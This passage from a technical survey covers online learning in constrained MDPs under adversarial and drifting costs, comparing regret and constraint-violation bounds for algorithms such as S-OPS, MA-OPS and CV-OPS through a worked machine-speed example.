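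Finally, the opponent has to keep changing the costs by large amounts. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* gives bounds of order √T + C for regret and positive violation, where C measures how adversarial the rewards and costs are. C is of order T only in the worst case.

### A fraction of the best reward

An agent that cannot match the benchmark may still secure part of the reward. Suppose some policy stays below the limit by at least ρ in every episode, however the costs change. Here, ρ is the feasibility margin in the worst episode. Suppose also that each of the H steps adds at most 1 to the excess over the limit, so no policy can exceed the limit by more than H.

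An agent could follow the benchmark policy with probability α and the safest policy otherwise. Its expected excess in any episode would then be at most

αH − (1 − α)ρ,

which is zero when α = ρ/(ρ + H). The mixture therefore meets the constraint in every episode. If rewards are never negative, it also earns at least a fraction ρ/(ρ + H) of the benchmark's reward.

The agent knows neither policy at the start and has to learn as it goes. *Online Learning in CMDPs* (Stradi, Germano and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm for constrained MDPs that guarantees a fraction of this kind under adversarial costs. The algorithm is *best-of-both-worlds*, so it needs no advance information about whether costs are adversarial or stochastic. If they are stochastic and the margin is large enough, its regret against the full benchmark and its constraint violation are both of order √T. The algorithm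 does require full information after each episode.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement and proved that the fraction ρ/(ρ + H) is achievable. Its algorithm is a primal-dual method. Such methods can fail if the penalty on violations grows too large, and earlier ones for adversarial costs used a known margin to cap it. The new algorithm instead updates both the policy and the penalty in ways that have low regret over every stretch of episodes, not only over the whole run. The paper proves that this keeps the penalty below 112mH²/ρ², where m is the number of constraints, even though the algorithm is not given ρ.

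Both proofs apply only to long runs. The 2025 theorem requires the margin ρ to be at least H√(112m)/T^(1/8). For the two-speed machine, with one step, one constraint and a margin of 0.3, the run must last about 2.4 trillion days. The 2024 paper's corresponding condition requires about 2.4 billion days. In runs shorter than that, neither theorem guarantees a fraction of the reward under adversarial costs.

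The fraction can also be small. Suppose running the machine fast costs 0.1 on an ordinary day and 1 in a heatwave, which comes without warning on one day in a thousand. Running slow still costs nothing and earns 0.4, and the limit is still 0.3. A fast day costs about 0.1 on average, which is within the limit, so the benchmark runs fast every day and earns 1 a day. The fraction is 0.3/1.3, so the guarantee is about 0.23 a day, less than the 0.4 from always running slow.

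A newer algorithm keeps a set of allowed policies and changes it as it observes violations, rather than using Lagrange multipliers. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies problems without states, explains that the set must always contain a good policy, but that a set that is too large leads to large violations. Moving the set towards feasible policies is enough to obtain a fraction of the best reward.

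Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, apply this idea to constrained MDPs. Their algorithm estimates each cost from past observations. While the total violation stays within a range that chance could explain, the algorithm weights all observations equally, which suits stochastic costs. Once the total leaves that range, it gives recent observations more weight. The bound on violation no longer depends on the margin, and the bound on reward guarantees a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward attainable without constraints. However, the paper defines the margin more strictly, requiring it to hold for every state and action that the safest policy uses, not only for the episode as a whole.

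The fraction can apply even to a benchmark that changes its decision every round, because mixing with a safe decision works in each round separately. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) uses such a benchmark for allocation problems without states.

### A benchmark that is safe in every episode

The other way to avoid the impossibility result is to compare the agent only with policies that meet the constraint in every episode. In the game, such a policy can be bold at most half the time, because its expected penalty must not exceed 0 even in a harsh round. If half the rounds are harsh, it earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A learner cannot achieve the hindsight reward of 1, but it can secure 1/2, so it can meet this benchmark.

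For the machine with occasional heatwaves, the new benchmark runs fast 30% of the time and earns 0.58. The new benchmark always earns at least ρ/(ρ + H) of the old benchmark's reward, because the mixture described above is safe in every episode. An algorithm with sublinear regret against the new benchmark therefore also earns at least this fraction of the old benchmark's reward, up to a sublinear loss.

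Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues also analysed their algorithm against this benchmark. Under adversarial costs, its regret and cumulative violation are of order √T with a sufficient margin and T^(3/4) without one. Zhu and colleagues then achieved regret and positive violation of order √K over K episodes with no margin, for stochastic rewards and adversarial costs.

*Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Roy and Das, 2026) allows both rewards and costs to be adversarial. Roy and Das treat each episode as one round of a convex optimisation problem, which is possible because a policy's expected reward and cost are linear in how often it takes each action in each state. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2023) covers such problems without states, where the learner sees each cost and constraint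 only after acting. Roy and Das again obtain √K regret and √K positive violation, without needing a feasibility margin or a known safe policy.

Their result covers finite sets of states and actions. Yu and colleagues later proved the same rates for linear models, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Neither the bounds nor the computing time depends on the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for such models with adversarial rewards had bounds of order K^(3/4) and required stochastic costs. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, K^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √K is 1,000.

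The method of Yu and colleagues uses a price that grows exponentially. Let Z be the running total of estimated cost over the limit, after small corrections. The price on cost is γe^(γZ), where γ is of order 1/√K. The main step of the proof, leaving out constants and logarithms, is the inequality

regret + e^(γZ) ≤ √K.

The exponential is positive, so the regret is at most of order √K. Because rewards are bounded, the regret is at least −HK, so e^(γZ) is at most about HK. Taking logarithms gives Z ≤ ln(HK)/γ, which is √K times a logarithm. The argument does not use a feasibility margin.

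The proof compares the agent's reward and weighted cost with those of the new benchmark policy, and the weight on cost varies from episode to episode. If the benchmark policy is within the limit in every episode, its weighted excess over the limit is never positive, whatever the weight. A policy that meets the limit only on average might exceed it in the episodes where the weight is high, and the comparison would then fail.

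Yu and colleagues change two parts of the algorithm to bound positive violation. Episodes below the limit no longer reduce the total Z, and the penalty weight affects the policy update only for episodes whose estimated cost reaches the limit. These changes prevent the agent from using safe episodes to offset later violations.

### What the newest results assume

All of these theorems assume that the dynamics are fixed, although the agent may have to learn them. They therefore cover a heating system whose tariff and comfort limits change, but not one whose heat pump wears out.

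These results also depend on what feedback the learner receives. Yu and colleagues assume full information about both rewards and costs, while Zhu and colleagues assume it for adversarial costs but not for rewards. Full information might be available for a comfort limit set by a known schedule. It usually would not be for collision costs, since braking does not reveal what would have happened if the car had driven on. Roy and Das prove their rates under bandit feedback as well, so full information is not necessary for small state spaces. Yu and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm for linear models with adversarial costs and bandit feedback.

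Linear models also require the designer to supply suitable features. With ten features and ten steps, the bound of Yu and colleagues stays above the largest possible total violation for about the first 1.5 million episodes, even with all constants set to 1 and the logarithms omitted.

The benchmark may be poor, because a single bad episode restricts it for the whole run. In the machine example, a heatwave on one day in a thousand lowers the benchmark's reward from 1 to 0.58. A machine that ran slow only in heatwaves would stay within the limit every day and earn 0.9994, but an agent can have zero regret while earning much less. If a weather forecast is available, the designer can include it in the state so that the benchmark policy can use it too. If every policy exceeds the limit on even one day, no benchmark policy exists and the theorem does not apply.

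### How many unsafe episodes a √K bound allows

Under a bound of order √K, the permitted total violation grows with the length of the run. Suppose the bound on positive violation is 10√K, where 10 stands for the constants omitted from the notation. In the original machine example, a policy that always runs fast exceeds the limit by 0.7 a day.

| Days in the run | Total violation allowed | Always-fast days allowed | Share of the run |
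|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 1,400 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 14,300 | 1.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | about 143,000 | 0.14% |

If the bound applies only to the total at the end of the run, all of these days may come at the beginning, which in a million-day run would mean running fast every day for 39 years. If the same bound holds after every day, the machine can begin with at most 204 always-fast days in a row, but it may still have had 14,300 by the end.

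Early violations can also follow directly from how such an algorithm works. Take a simplified version of the exponential price with γ = 0.001, which suits a million days, and an agent that chooses the better speed at the current price. The price starts at 0.001, and the agent runs the machine fast until the price reaches 0.6. That requires a total excess of about 6,400, which takes about 9,100 days to build up. A larger γ would raise the price sooner, but the proof needs γ to be of order 1/√K to keep the regret low.

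The constants in published theorems can be much larger than 10. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues state theirs explicitly. Suppose the machine is planned to run for ten million days and the bound must hold with 95% confidence. Until about day 4.9 million, their bound on cumulative violation is higher than the total from running fast every day, so an operator could not rely on the theorem for assurance about the first year, or even the first century. The bound is a worst case, though, and in their simulations with stochastic costs, the algorithm accumulated less violation than two established methods.

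To rule out unsafe episodes from the start, the learner needs more knowledge, such as the strictly safe policy that Stradi and colleagues give it in their work on stochastic costs.

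## Proofs for constraints that drift by a limited amount

The guarantees for arbitrary costs assume fixed dynamics and compare the agent with one policy that is safe in every episode. Neither condition suits a machine that wears out. Proofs that instead assume a limit on the total change can let the dynamics change too and compare the agent with the best policy for each episode. Ding and Lavaei proved the first bounds of this kind for constrained MDPs, but their measure of violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

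### A machine that ages

Suppose wear raises the cost of a slow day from 0 to 0.2. A fast day still costs 1 and the limit is still 0.3. The old policy of running fast 30% of the time now has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The best policy within the limit runs fast 12.5% of the time and earns 0.475 a day instead of 0.58.

If the agent keeps the old policy for 50 days after the change, it exceeds the limit by 0.14 a day, for a total violation of 7. It then runs slow every day, staying 0.1 below the limit. After 70 such days, the cumulative violation is back at zero, but the positive violation is still 7.

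Dynamic regret does not reveal the delay either. The agent earns 0.105 a day more than the benchmark for the first 50 days, then 0.075 a day less for the next 70. The total gain and the total loss are both 5.25, so on day 120 the agent has zero regret and zero cumulative violation, even though its policy was over the limit for 50 days.

Zhu and colleagues criticise the work on variation budgets for allowing such cancellation. Ding and Lavaei defend using the cumulative measure for supply chains and energy systems, where supply has to match demand only in the long run. They add that an agent may be unable to meet the limit in every episode when the cost changes and is not known in advance.

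### How the restarted primal-dual method works

Ding and Lavaei let rewards, costs and dynamics all change, and give the agent only bandit feedback. Their budget B adds up the changes in all three, plus the changes in the best policy from one episode to the next. They assume the designer knows B or an upper bound on it.

1. **Estimate values.** From recent data, the agent estimates the reward and cost that follow each action. The estimates are optimistic: where data are scarce, the agent raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost.
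2. **Update the policy.** It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(α(Q_r − λQ_c)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here Q_r and Q_c are the estimated reward and cost, λ is the price on cost and α is a step size.
3. **Update the price.** It changes λ to λ + η(V_c − d − ξλ), where V_c is the policy's estimated cost, d is the limit and η is another step size. The term ξλ pulls the price towards zero. The agent then cuts off any value below zero or above a cap χ.
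4. **Restart.** At fixed intervals it discards its old data. At separate fixed intervals it resets the policy so that every action is equally likely. It keeps the price.

On the ageing machine, the price update at first makes matters worse. Before the change, fast and slow days have equal value at the right price, 0.6. Afterwards, a fast day at that price is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a slow day only 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28, so the agent runs the machine fast more often. In a simplified simulation with α = 1, η = 0.1 and no pull on the price, the share of fast days rises from 30% to 42% in eight days. It starts to fall only after the price passes 0.75, where fast and slow days again have equal value. This happens even though the simulated agent knows the new costs exactly from the first day.

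Restarts also reduce safety. Each restart resets the policy, which then runs the aged machine fast half the time, for an expected cost of 0.6. For a million episodes and a budget of 1, the theorem's schedule has about 100 restarts.

### A known margin or known local drift

The agent multiplies the estimated cost by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, so a larger multiplier amplifies any error in the estimate. The proof therefore needs either a limit on the multiplier or control over the direction of the error.

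A known margin bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ. Suppose that in every episode some policy stays at least γ below the limit. Define a policy's score as its reward plus λ times its unused allowance. At the optimal λ, no policy scores higher than the best reward attainable under the constraint. The safest policy scores at least its own reward plus λγ. Since total rewards lie between 0 and H, λγ is at most H, so the optimal λ is at most H/γ. Ding and Lavaei cap λ at twice this bound and drop the shrinkage towards zero. For the aged machine, γ is 0.1 and the bound is 10, while the optimal λ is 0.75.

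The alternative is to know the *local drift*, meaning how much the costs and dynamics change between one restart and the next. Every episode must still have a policy that stays within the limit, but the margin may be zero, in which case the optimal Lagrange multiplier may have no upper bound. The algorithm lowers its cost estimates by enough to cover the drift since the last restart, so that they do not overstate the true cost. Otherwise, a large multiplier could turn an overestimate into a large loss of reward. The pull towards zero keeps the multiplier stable.

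With a known margin and finite sets of S states and A actions, the regret and the cumulative violation over M episodes are both at most of order

γ⁻¹ S^(2/3) A^(1/3) H^(5/2) B^(1/3) M^(2/3).

The growth rate M^(2/3) is the same as for drifting rewards without constraints. For the aged machine, the relevant budget is 0.55, with 0.2 from the cost and 0.35 from the change in the best policy. With all constants set to 1 and logarithms omitted, the bound for a million days is about 103,000, which allows an average excess of 0.1 a day, a third of the limit. The worst-case bound is very loose here, since an agent that reacted within 50 days would have a violation of only 7.

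With known local drift instead of a margin, the designer can trade regret against violation. At one extreme, regret grows like M^(2/3) and violation like M^(5/6), or about 10,000 and 100,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constant factors. At the other, both grow like M^(3/4), or about 32,000. For the linear models that Ding and Lavaei also study, both grow like M^(3/4) with either a margin or known local drift.

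### Zero violation, eventually

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) aims for zero cumulative violation. Its method for small state spaces is model-free, meaning it learns action values without estimating the dynamics. The method divides K episodes into frames of K^(3/5)/B^(2/3) episodes, or about 4,000 for a million episodes and a budget B of 1. At the end of each frame, it resets its value estimates and adjusts the weight it gives the constraint.

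It also aims for a limit stricter than the real one by a safety allowance ε. This leaves εK of the real limit unused over K episodes. Wei and colleagues choose ε large enough for the unused part to outweigh the violations from estimation errors and slow changes in the penalty weight. Regret rises to order K^(4/5), or about 63,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constant factors, and the expected cumulative violation is zero.

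The result holds only when K is large enough that ε is at most half the feasibility margin. Because ε shrinks like K^(−1/5), K has to exceed the fifth power of a quantity that includes large constants and logarithms. For the machine before it ages, with a margin of 0.3 and a budget of 1, the theorem begins to apply after about 10⁴⁰ days. The zero violation is also a total in which slack on some days cancels violations on others, and the agent with the 50-day delay reaches the same total on day 120.

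The theorem also rules out abrupt change, because it requires the drift in each frame to be no more than the total budget divided by the number of frames. With a million episodes and B = 1, there are about 250 frames, so the drift in each can be at most 0.004. A machine that wears evenly could satisfy this condition, but one whose cost of running slowly jumps by 0.2 overnight could not. The version for linear models does not need the condition and has regret of order K^(3/4), but it takes more memory and computation when applied to a small state space.

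Ding and Lavaei left open what to do when the budget is unknown. Wei and colleagues address this with a *double restart*. They divide the run into epochs, each about 2,200 episodes in a run of a million, and start a fresh copy of the algorithm in each epoch with a guessed budget. A bandit algorithm chooses each guess from a short list and learns which guesses work well.

Wei and colleagues score a guess by counting an epoch's reward only if the epoch met the constraint, and always adding a small credit for low cost. Reward alone would favour guesses that lead to large violations. Without the credit, every epoch that broke the constraint would score zero, whether the violation was small or large.

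This raises regret to order K^(8/9), about 215,000 for a million episodes. The minimum run length now involves a ninth power instead of a fifth. The designer no longer needs to know the budget, but does need to know the feasibility margin because the list of guesses also depends on it.

In a simulated grid world, the known-budget version quickly learned a good policy that stayed within the limit. Two comparison methods, one for unconstrained environments that change and one for constrained environments that stay fixed, both broke the limit. The experiment supports combining restarts with a penalty for violating the constraint, but a run of practical length cannot test the theorem.

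### Corruption instead of variation

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) measures change differently and bounds positive violation. It assumes fixed dynamics and bandit feedback. Its benchmark is the best fixed policy that meets the constraint on average, which Mannor and colleagues used a game to show is unattainable when costs are arbitrary.

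If g_t is the vector of average costs in episode t, the corruption of the costs is

C = min over g of ‖g₁ − g‖ + ‖g₂ − g‖ + … + ‖g_T − g‖,

where the distance between two vectors adds up the differences over all states and actions. The fixed vector g is the best single description of the whole run. Stradi and colleagues define the corruption of the rewards in the same way and let C be the larger of the two.

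Suppose first that the designer knows C. After N visits to a state and action, the algorithm treats the true average cost as lying within

√(log term / 2N) + C/N + C/T

of the observed average. The square root covers chance. The term C/N is needed because changes that total C can shift an average of N observations by at most C/N, and C/T covers the gap between g and the average over the run. The algorithm then assumes the lowest cost and the highest reward within these ranges and computes the best policy that would meet the constraint.

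The benchmark policy also passes this test with high probability, so the algorithm never has to choose a policy with a lower estimated reward than the benchmark's. Because the test is optimistic, the chosen policy may exceed the real limit. The possible excess shrinks to roughly 1/√t + C/t by episode t. Over the run, it adds up to about √T + C, apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, and the regret has the same order.

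If the designer's guess for C is too low, the bound on violation still holds, but the algorithm may exclude the best policy and lose reward. If the guess is too high, the algorithm accepts too many policies, which weakens the bound.

When C is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run a master procedure over copies of the algorithm, each using a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on). A million episodes require 20 copies. In each episode the master picks one copy at random, favouring those that have done well, and only that copy learns from the result. The master scores each copy by its lost reward plus a penalty for positive violation.

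The penalty has to be high enough that a copy cannot gain by breaking the constraint. Stradi and colleagues prove that a penalty of H/ρ is enough, where ρ is the feasibility margin for the average costs. For the original machine, this is about 3.3. Always running fast then scores 1 − 3.3 × 0.7, or about −1.3, compared with 0.58 for the best policy within the limit. With m constraints, the master uses a penalty of (Hm + 1)/ρ, which is about 6.7 for this machine. The designer needs a lower bound on ρ to set this penalty. The regret and the positive violation remain of order √T + C.

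### One switch or a hundred bad days

The same environment can have low variation and high corruption. Suppose a cost is 0 for the first half of a run of T episodes and 1 for the second half. The variation is 1, because the cost changes once, by 1. The corruption C is T/2, because any fixed value g between 0 and 1 is off by g in half of the episodes and by 1 − g in the other half. The √T + C bound then grows in proportion to T, so it gives no useful guarantee.

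The comparison reverses for brief disturbances. A cost that jumps to 1 on a hundred separate days and returns to 0 after each has a corruption of 100 but a variation of 200, because variation counts both the rise and the fall. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the two kinds of bound are as follows.

| How the cost changes | Variation B | Corruption C | B^(1/3)T^(2/3) | √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
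| One permanent switch from 0 to 1 halfway | 1 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 501,000 |
| Steady rise from 0 to 1 | 1 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 251,000 |
| 100 separate days at 1, otherwise 0 | 200 | 100 | 58,500 | 1,100 |
| Alternates between 0 and 1 every day | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 501,000 |

A bound based on variation is more useful when the designer expects wear, while a bound based on corruption is better for occasional sensor faults or holidays. Neither helps when the cost alternates daily, but a designer who knows the pattern can include the day in the state.

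The columns use different benchmarks. The benchmark for the variation bounds changes its policy in every episode but must meet the limit each time. Stradi and colleagues compare with one fixed policy, which may exceed the limit in some episodes and make up for it in others. They point out that either benchmark can be more demanding.

### Changing rewards and changing constraints

As Stradi and colleagues define corruption, C is also large when the reward for running fast fluctuates wildly, even if the cost of running fast never changes. The bound on constraint violation is then large too, although *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* had already shown that an agent can handle arbitrary rewards when the costs come from a fixed distribution.

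*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* removes this anomaly for bandit problems. Rewards can change arbitrarily, and C depends only on the constraints. Under full information, regret and positive violation are of order √T + C, and the algorithm does not need to know C or use a master procedure.

Since the algorithm does not know C, its ranges of possible costs are too narrow and may exclude the best policy. A mixture of that policy with a strictly safe one remains allowed. With a margin ρ, the share of the best policy in round t can be

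ρ / (ρ + 2C/t),

which approaches 1 as t grows. The reward lost by mixing is at most about 2C/(ρt) in round t, and these losses add up to 2C/ρ times a logarithm. The algorithm has to follow a benchmark that changes along with the mixture. It does so by always keeping a little probability on every option, so that it can return to options it had nearly abandoned.

Bandit feedback about the constraints makes this harder because the error from corruption shrinks only as the agent tries an option more often. When rewards change arbitrarily, the agent may rarely try the options that the best policy uses. The algorithm therefore begins by trying each option about √T times. Positive violation stays at order √T + C, but the regret bound rises from √T + C to √T + C√T. For a million rounds and C = 100, the regret bound rises from 1,100 to 101,000. Exploring for T^(2/3) rounds per option would lower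 the regret bound to about 20,000 but raise the violation bound to about 10,000. The paper conjectures, without proof, that some extra regret is unavoidable.

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) also separates changes in rewards from changes in constraints, but it uses dynamic regret and lets slack in some rounds cancel violations in others. The cumulative violation is of order √T however the constraints change, provided one strategy is strictly safe in every round. The regret bound is the smaller of √(PT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where P measures how much the benchmark's decisions change and V measures the variation in rewards alone. These rates require knowing P and V in advance. Without that knowledge, the bounds rise to √P·T^(2/3) and V^(1/3)T^(7/9).

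The part of the bound that depends only on V is doubtful when constraints are arbitrary. Suppose the machine has two equally profitable fast settings, and each morning a hidden coin flip determines which one is 1 over the limit and which is 0.5 under it. The rewards never change, so V is zero, and the benchmark picks the right setting every day. An agent that cannot see the coin exceeds the limit by 0.25 a day on average unless it regularly runs slow, so either its lost reward or its total violation grows in proportion to T. The bound with P avoids this problem because the benchmark changes its setting about every other day, so P also grows in proportion to T.

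### Who could know the budget or the margin?

The algorithms differ most in what the designer has to supply.

| Algorithm | Can the dynamics change? | What the designer must know | Can violations cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | yes | total budget, and either the margin or the local drift | yes |
| Wei and colleagues, small state space | yes | total budget, with drift spread evenly | yes |
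| The same with a double restart | yes | margin, with drift spread evenly | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, known corruption | no | corruption C | no |
| The same with a master procedure | no | lower bound on the margin | no |
| *Truly Adapting* | not applicable (no states) | nothing, but a margin must exist | no |

Setting a budget requires predicting future change. Ding and Lavaei suggest that local drift could be estimated from forecasts of demand in energy systems and supply chains. They also mention a robot that chases a moving target through a maze, where only the reward changes and the walls stay fixed, so the local drift of the constraint is zero. For the ageing machine, the manufacturer's wear data might provide a limit on how much the cost can rise in a year, but it would not cover a fault that nobody has seen before. Local drift is even harder to know, because the designer has to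 predict in which period the change will happen.

Even predictable change can use up the variation budget. If a cost rises by 0.2 every morning and falls by 0.2 every night, each day adds 0.4 to the variation. The budget must then grow in proportion to the length of the run, and the bounds no longer guarantee that the average violation goes to zero. Including the time of day in the state solves this problem, as Yuan and colleagues did for the electricity tariff.

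Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, studies such a daily cycle in online advertising, where a bidding agent must spend a set budget over the day while traffic and competition rise and fall. He analyses a simplified linear model of the price and the policy near the best solution. If only the level of spending oscillates, the price oscillates too, partly because the right price itself moves, which no choice of step size can prevent.

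Oscillations during training can grow when the policy's effect on cost changes over the day and the algorithm measures cost in two ways. In three widely used code libraries, the policy update uses a learned cost estimate, which lags behind the environment, while the update to the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) uses the cost just observed. The oscillations grow if the mismatch between these two measures is large enough and varies at about twice the system's natural frequency. The libraries' default step sizes make this more likely because the multiplier changes over a hundred times faster than the policy, whereas the usual convergence proofs assume it changes more slowly. Baelde found the predicted oscillations in a deep reinforcement learning agent and suppressed them by using one cost estimate for both updates. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm also uses one estimate for both,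 so its theorem does not cover the common implementations.

A lower bound on the margin is easier to obtain than a budget, at least while the environment is fixed. Zuo and Stradi assume that the designer knows one safe policy and an upper limit on its cost. An engineer who has tested slow running and is sure that it costs at most 0.1 can claim a margin of at least 0.2, without knowing that the true margin is 0.3. But once wear raises the cost to 0.2, the true margin is 0.1 and the claim is false. The theorems for changing constraints assume a margin that lasts for the whole run, so a test on the first day is not enough.

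Some systems have an action whose constraint cost cannot drift. If switching the machine off always has zero cost, the margin is 0.3 however badly the machine wears, so the designer can state it in advance. A car on a motorway or a heating system in winter has no such action, because stopping is hazardous.

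## Proofs that a constraint holds in every episode

The proofs for drifting constraints bound the total violation, so an agent can still exceed the limit for a while after each change. When the costs are unknown but come from a fixed distribution, an agent can satisfy the constraint in every episode, even if the rewards change arbitrarily, but it must start with a policy that its designer already knows is safe.

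### Starting without a safe policy

Suppose the labels have come off the machine's two buttons. One button runs it fast at a cost of 1, the other runs it slowly at no cost, and the limit is still 0.3. A policy that is safe whichever button is which would have to press each one at most 30% of the time, which is impossible because it has to press one of them every day. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further information, no algorithm can both be safe in every episode and have sublinear regret, even in problems without states.

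Learners that lack this information must accept some violation. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) handled arbitrary rewards and stochastic costs with regret and cumulative violation of order √T, but its measure of violation let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. SV-OPS, the first of three algorithms by Stradi and colleagues, removes this cancellation. Like the method for corrupted costs, it assumes the lowest plausible cost for every action, so it never excludes the best policy but may choose unsafe ones early in the run. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* achieves the same rate for stochastic rewards with less computation. Its penalty weight on cost is zero when the optimistic cost estimate is within the limit and a fixed high value otherwise.

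Another of the three algorithms, CV-OPS, assumes that a strictly safe policy exists and searches for one. One learning procedure looks for policies with low violation, and a second finds the constraint those policies violate most. Once the accumulated slack is too large to be due to chance, CV-OPS's baseline becomes a random mixture of all the policies it has tried, and it is safe in every episode from then on.

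The bound on the length of this search is of order 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the feasibility margin. It does not grow with the length of the run, so the total violation is "constant", but the constant can be very large. For the machine, with a margin of 0.3 and a confidence parameter of 0.01, the bound is about 600 million days, even with the terms for the two learning procedures set to zero.

### The mixing rule

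The remaining algorithm, S-OPS, starts from a known safe policy, the *baseline*. Such a policy is often available, because many systems have a "do nothing" option that breaks no constraint. Let α be the limit, β the baseline's expected cost and w a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of the new policy that the agent would like to try. If w is at or below α, the agent uses the new policy. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin before the episode and follows the baseline throughout with probability

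λ = (w − α)/(w − β).

The expected cost is then at most λβ + (1 − λ)w = w − λ(w − β) = w − (w − α) = α.

If the engineer has tested slow running and is sure that its cost is at most 0.1, then β = 0.1. With α = 0.3 and w = 0.7, the agent uses the baseline two thirds of the time, and the bound on expected cost is 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.3. When more data lower w to 0.4, the agent uses the baseline one third of the time, and the bound is still 0.3. With several constraints, the agent calculates λ for each one that the new policy might break and uses the largest.

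Before the first day, the agent has no data and must assume that w is 1. It then uses the baseline on 78% of days and tries something else on the other 22%. The agent needs this early exploration because if it stayed with the baseline until it was sure of an alternative, it might never collect the data to become sure.

S-OPS chooses the new policy in the same way as SV-OPS, optimistically assuming low costs. To decide how often to use that policy, it calculates w pessimistically, using the high end of each cost range and, for each state and action, the highest probability of reaching it under any plausible dynamics.

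These ranges shrink slowly. For a 95% chance that the constraint holds throughout a million days, each cost estimate for the machine needs an error allowance of about 8.7/√N after N trials. Since w can exceed the limit by up to twice this allowance, the agent needs about 30,000 trials of each speed to be certain that w falls to 0.4.

The guarantee applies to the average taken before the coin toss. If the new policy's true expected cost is 0.7, the machine runs under a policy with more than twice the permitted cost on a third of days. The guarantee can also fail, with a probability the designer chooses, if the true costs lie outside the calculated ranges. In that case, the theorem puts no limit on how many episodes are unsafe.

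*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes the policy in small steps. No update may use up more than half of the margin by which the agent is confident of satisfying the constraints, so a policy with a margin of 0.2 leads to one with at least 0.1. Ten such updates could still reduce the margin to 0.0002. The method therefore adds a barrier term to its objective, which pushes the policy away from any constraint limit it approaches. Under the theorem's assumptions, every policy that the agent runs keeps a fixed minimum margin. The permitted failure probability is Tδ for T updates, so a long run needs a very small δ and therefore more data per update.

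### Learning a better baseline

Let d be the starting margin, α − β. Under the mixing rule, the number of baseline episodes for each episode with the new policy averages

λ/(1 − λ) = (w − α)/d.

With w = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the agent needs two baseline days for each day of exploration. A small margin makes exploration rare. If the only policy with a safety record runs the machine fast 29% of the time, d is 0.01. With w still at 0.7, the agent could then try the new policy on only one day in 41.

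The same formula explains the regret. Each use of the new policy adds data and reduces the possible excess w − α. Over T episodes, the excesses from those in which the agent uses the new policy add up to about √T. Dividing by d gives about √T/d baseline episodes, each of which may lose reward. Zuo and Stradi proved this bound in October 2026. The original analysis of S-OPS gave √T/d² for margins below 1 because it did not account for how often the agent used each new policy.

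Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the small margin to find a policy with a larger one.

1. From the data so far, it finds the policy with the largest margin under favourable assumptions about costs and dynamics. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ρ, the largest margin that any policy has.
2. If the starting margin is at least half of this value, the search ends and MA-OPS keeps the old baseline.
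3. Otherwise it recalculates the new policy's margin under unfavourable assumptions. If the result is at least half of the optimistic value, the new policy becomes the baseline.
4. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the new policy with the old baseline by the S-OPS rule, waits until the coin selects the new policy, adds the resulting data and returns to the first step.

The search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes and meets the constraint in all of them. It ends with a margin of at least ρ/2, and MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the chosen baseline. In the machine example with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the new margin is at least 0.15. With w = 0.7, the agent could then try a new policy on 27% of days instead of about 2.4%. The engineer who started with a margin of 0.2 would gain little from the search, since 0.2 is already above the guaranteed 0.15.

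The total regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The starting margin now affects only a cost that does not grow with the length of the run.

Earlier algorithms gave the same safety guarantee but required rewards to come from a fixed distribution. Liu and colleagues introduced OptPess-LP in 2021. DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) followed in 2022 with a better dependence on the number of states, and DOPE+ improved the dependence on episode length in 2025. The table shows the bounds that Zuo and Stradi compare, evaluated for a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

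| Algorithm | Rewards | Safe baseline given? | Regret bound for small margins | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | stochastic | yes | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE+ | stochastic | yes | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | arbitrary | yes | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | arbitrary | yes | √T/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | arbitrary | yes | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 3,700 |
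| CV-OPS | arbitrary | no | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 11,200 |

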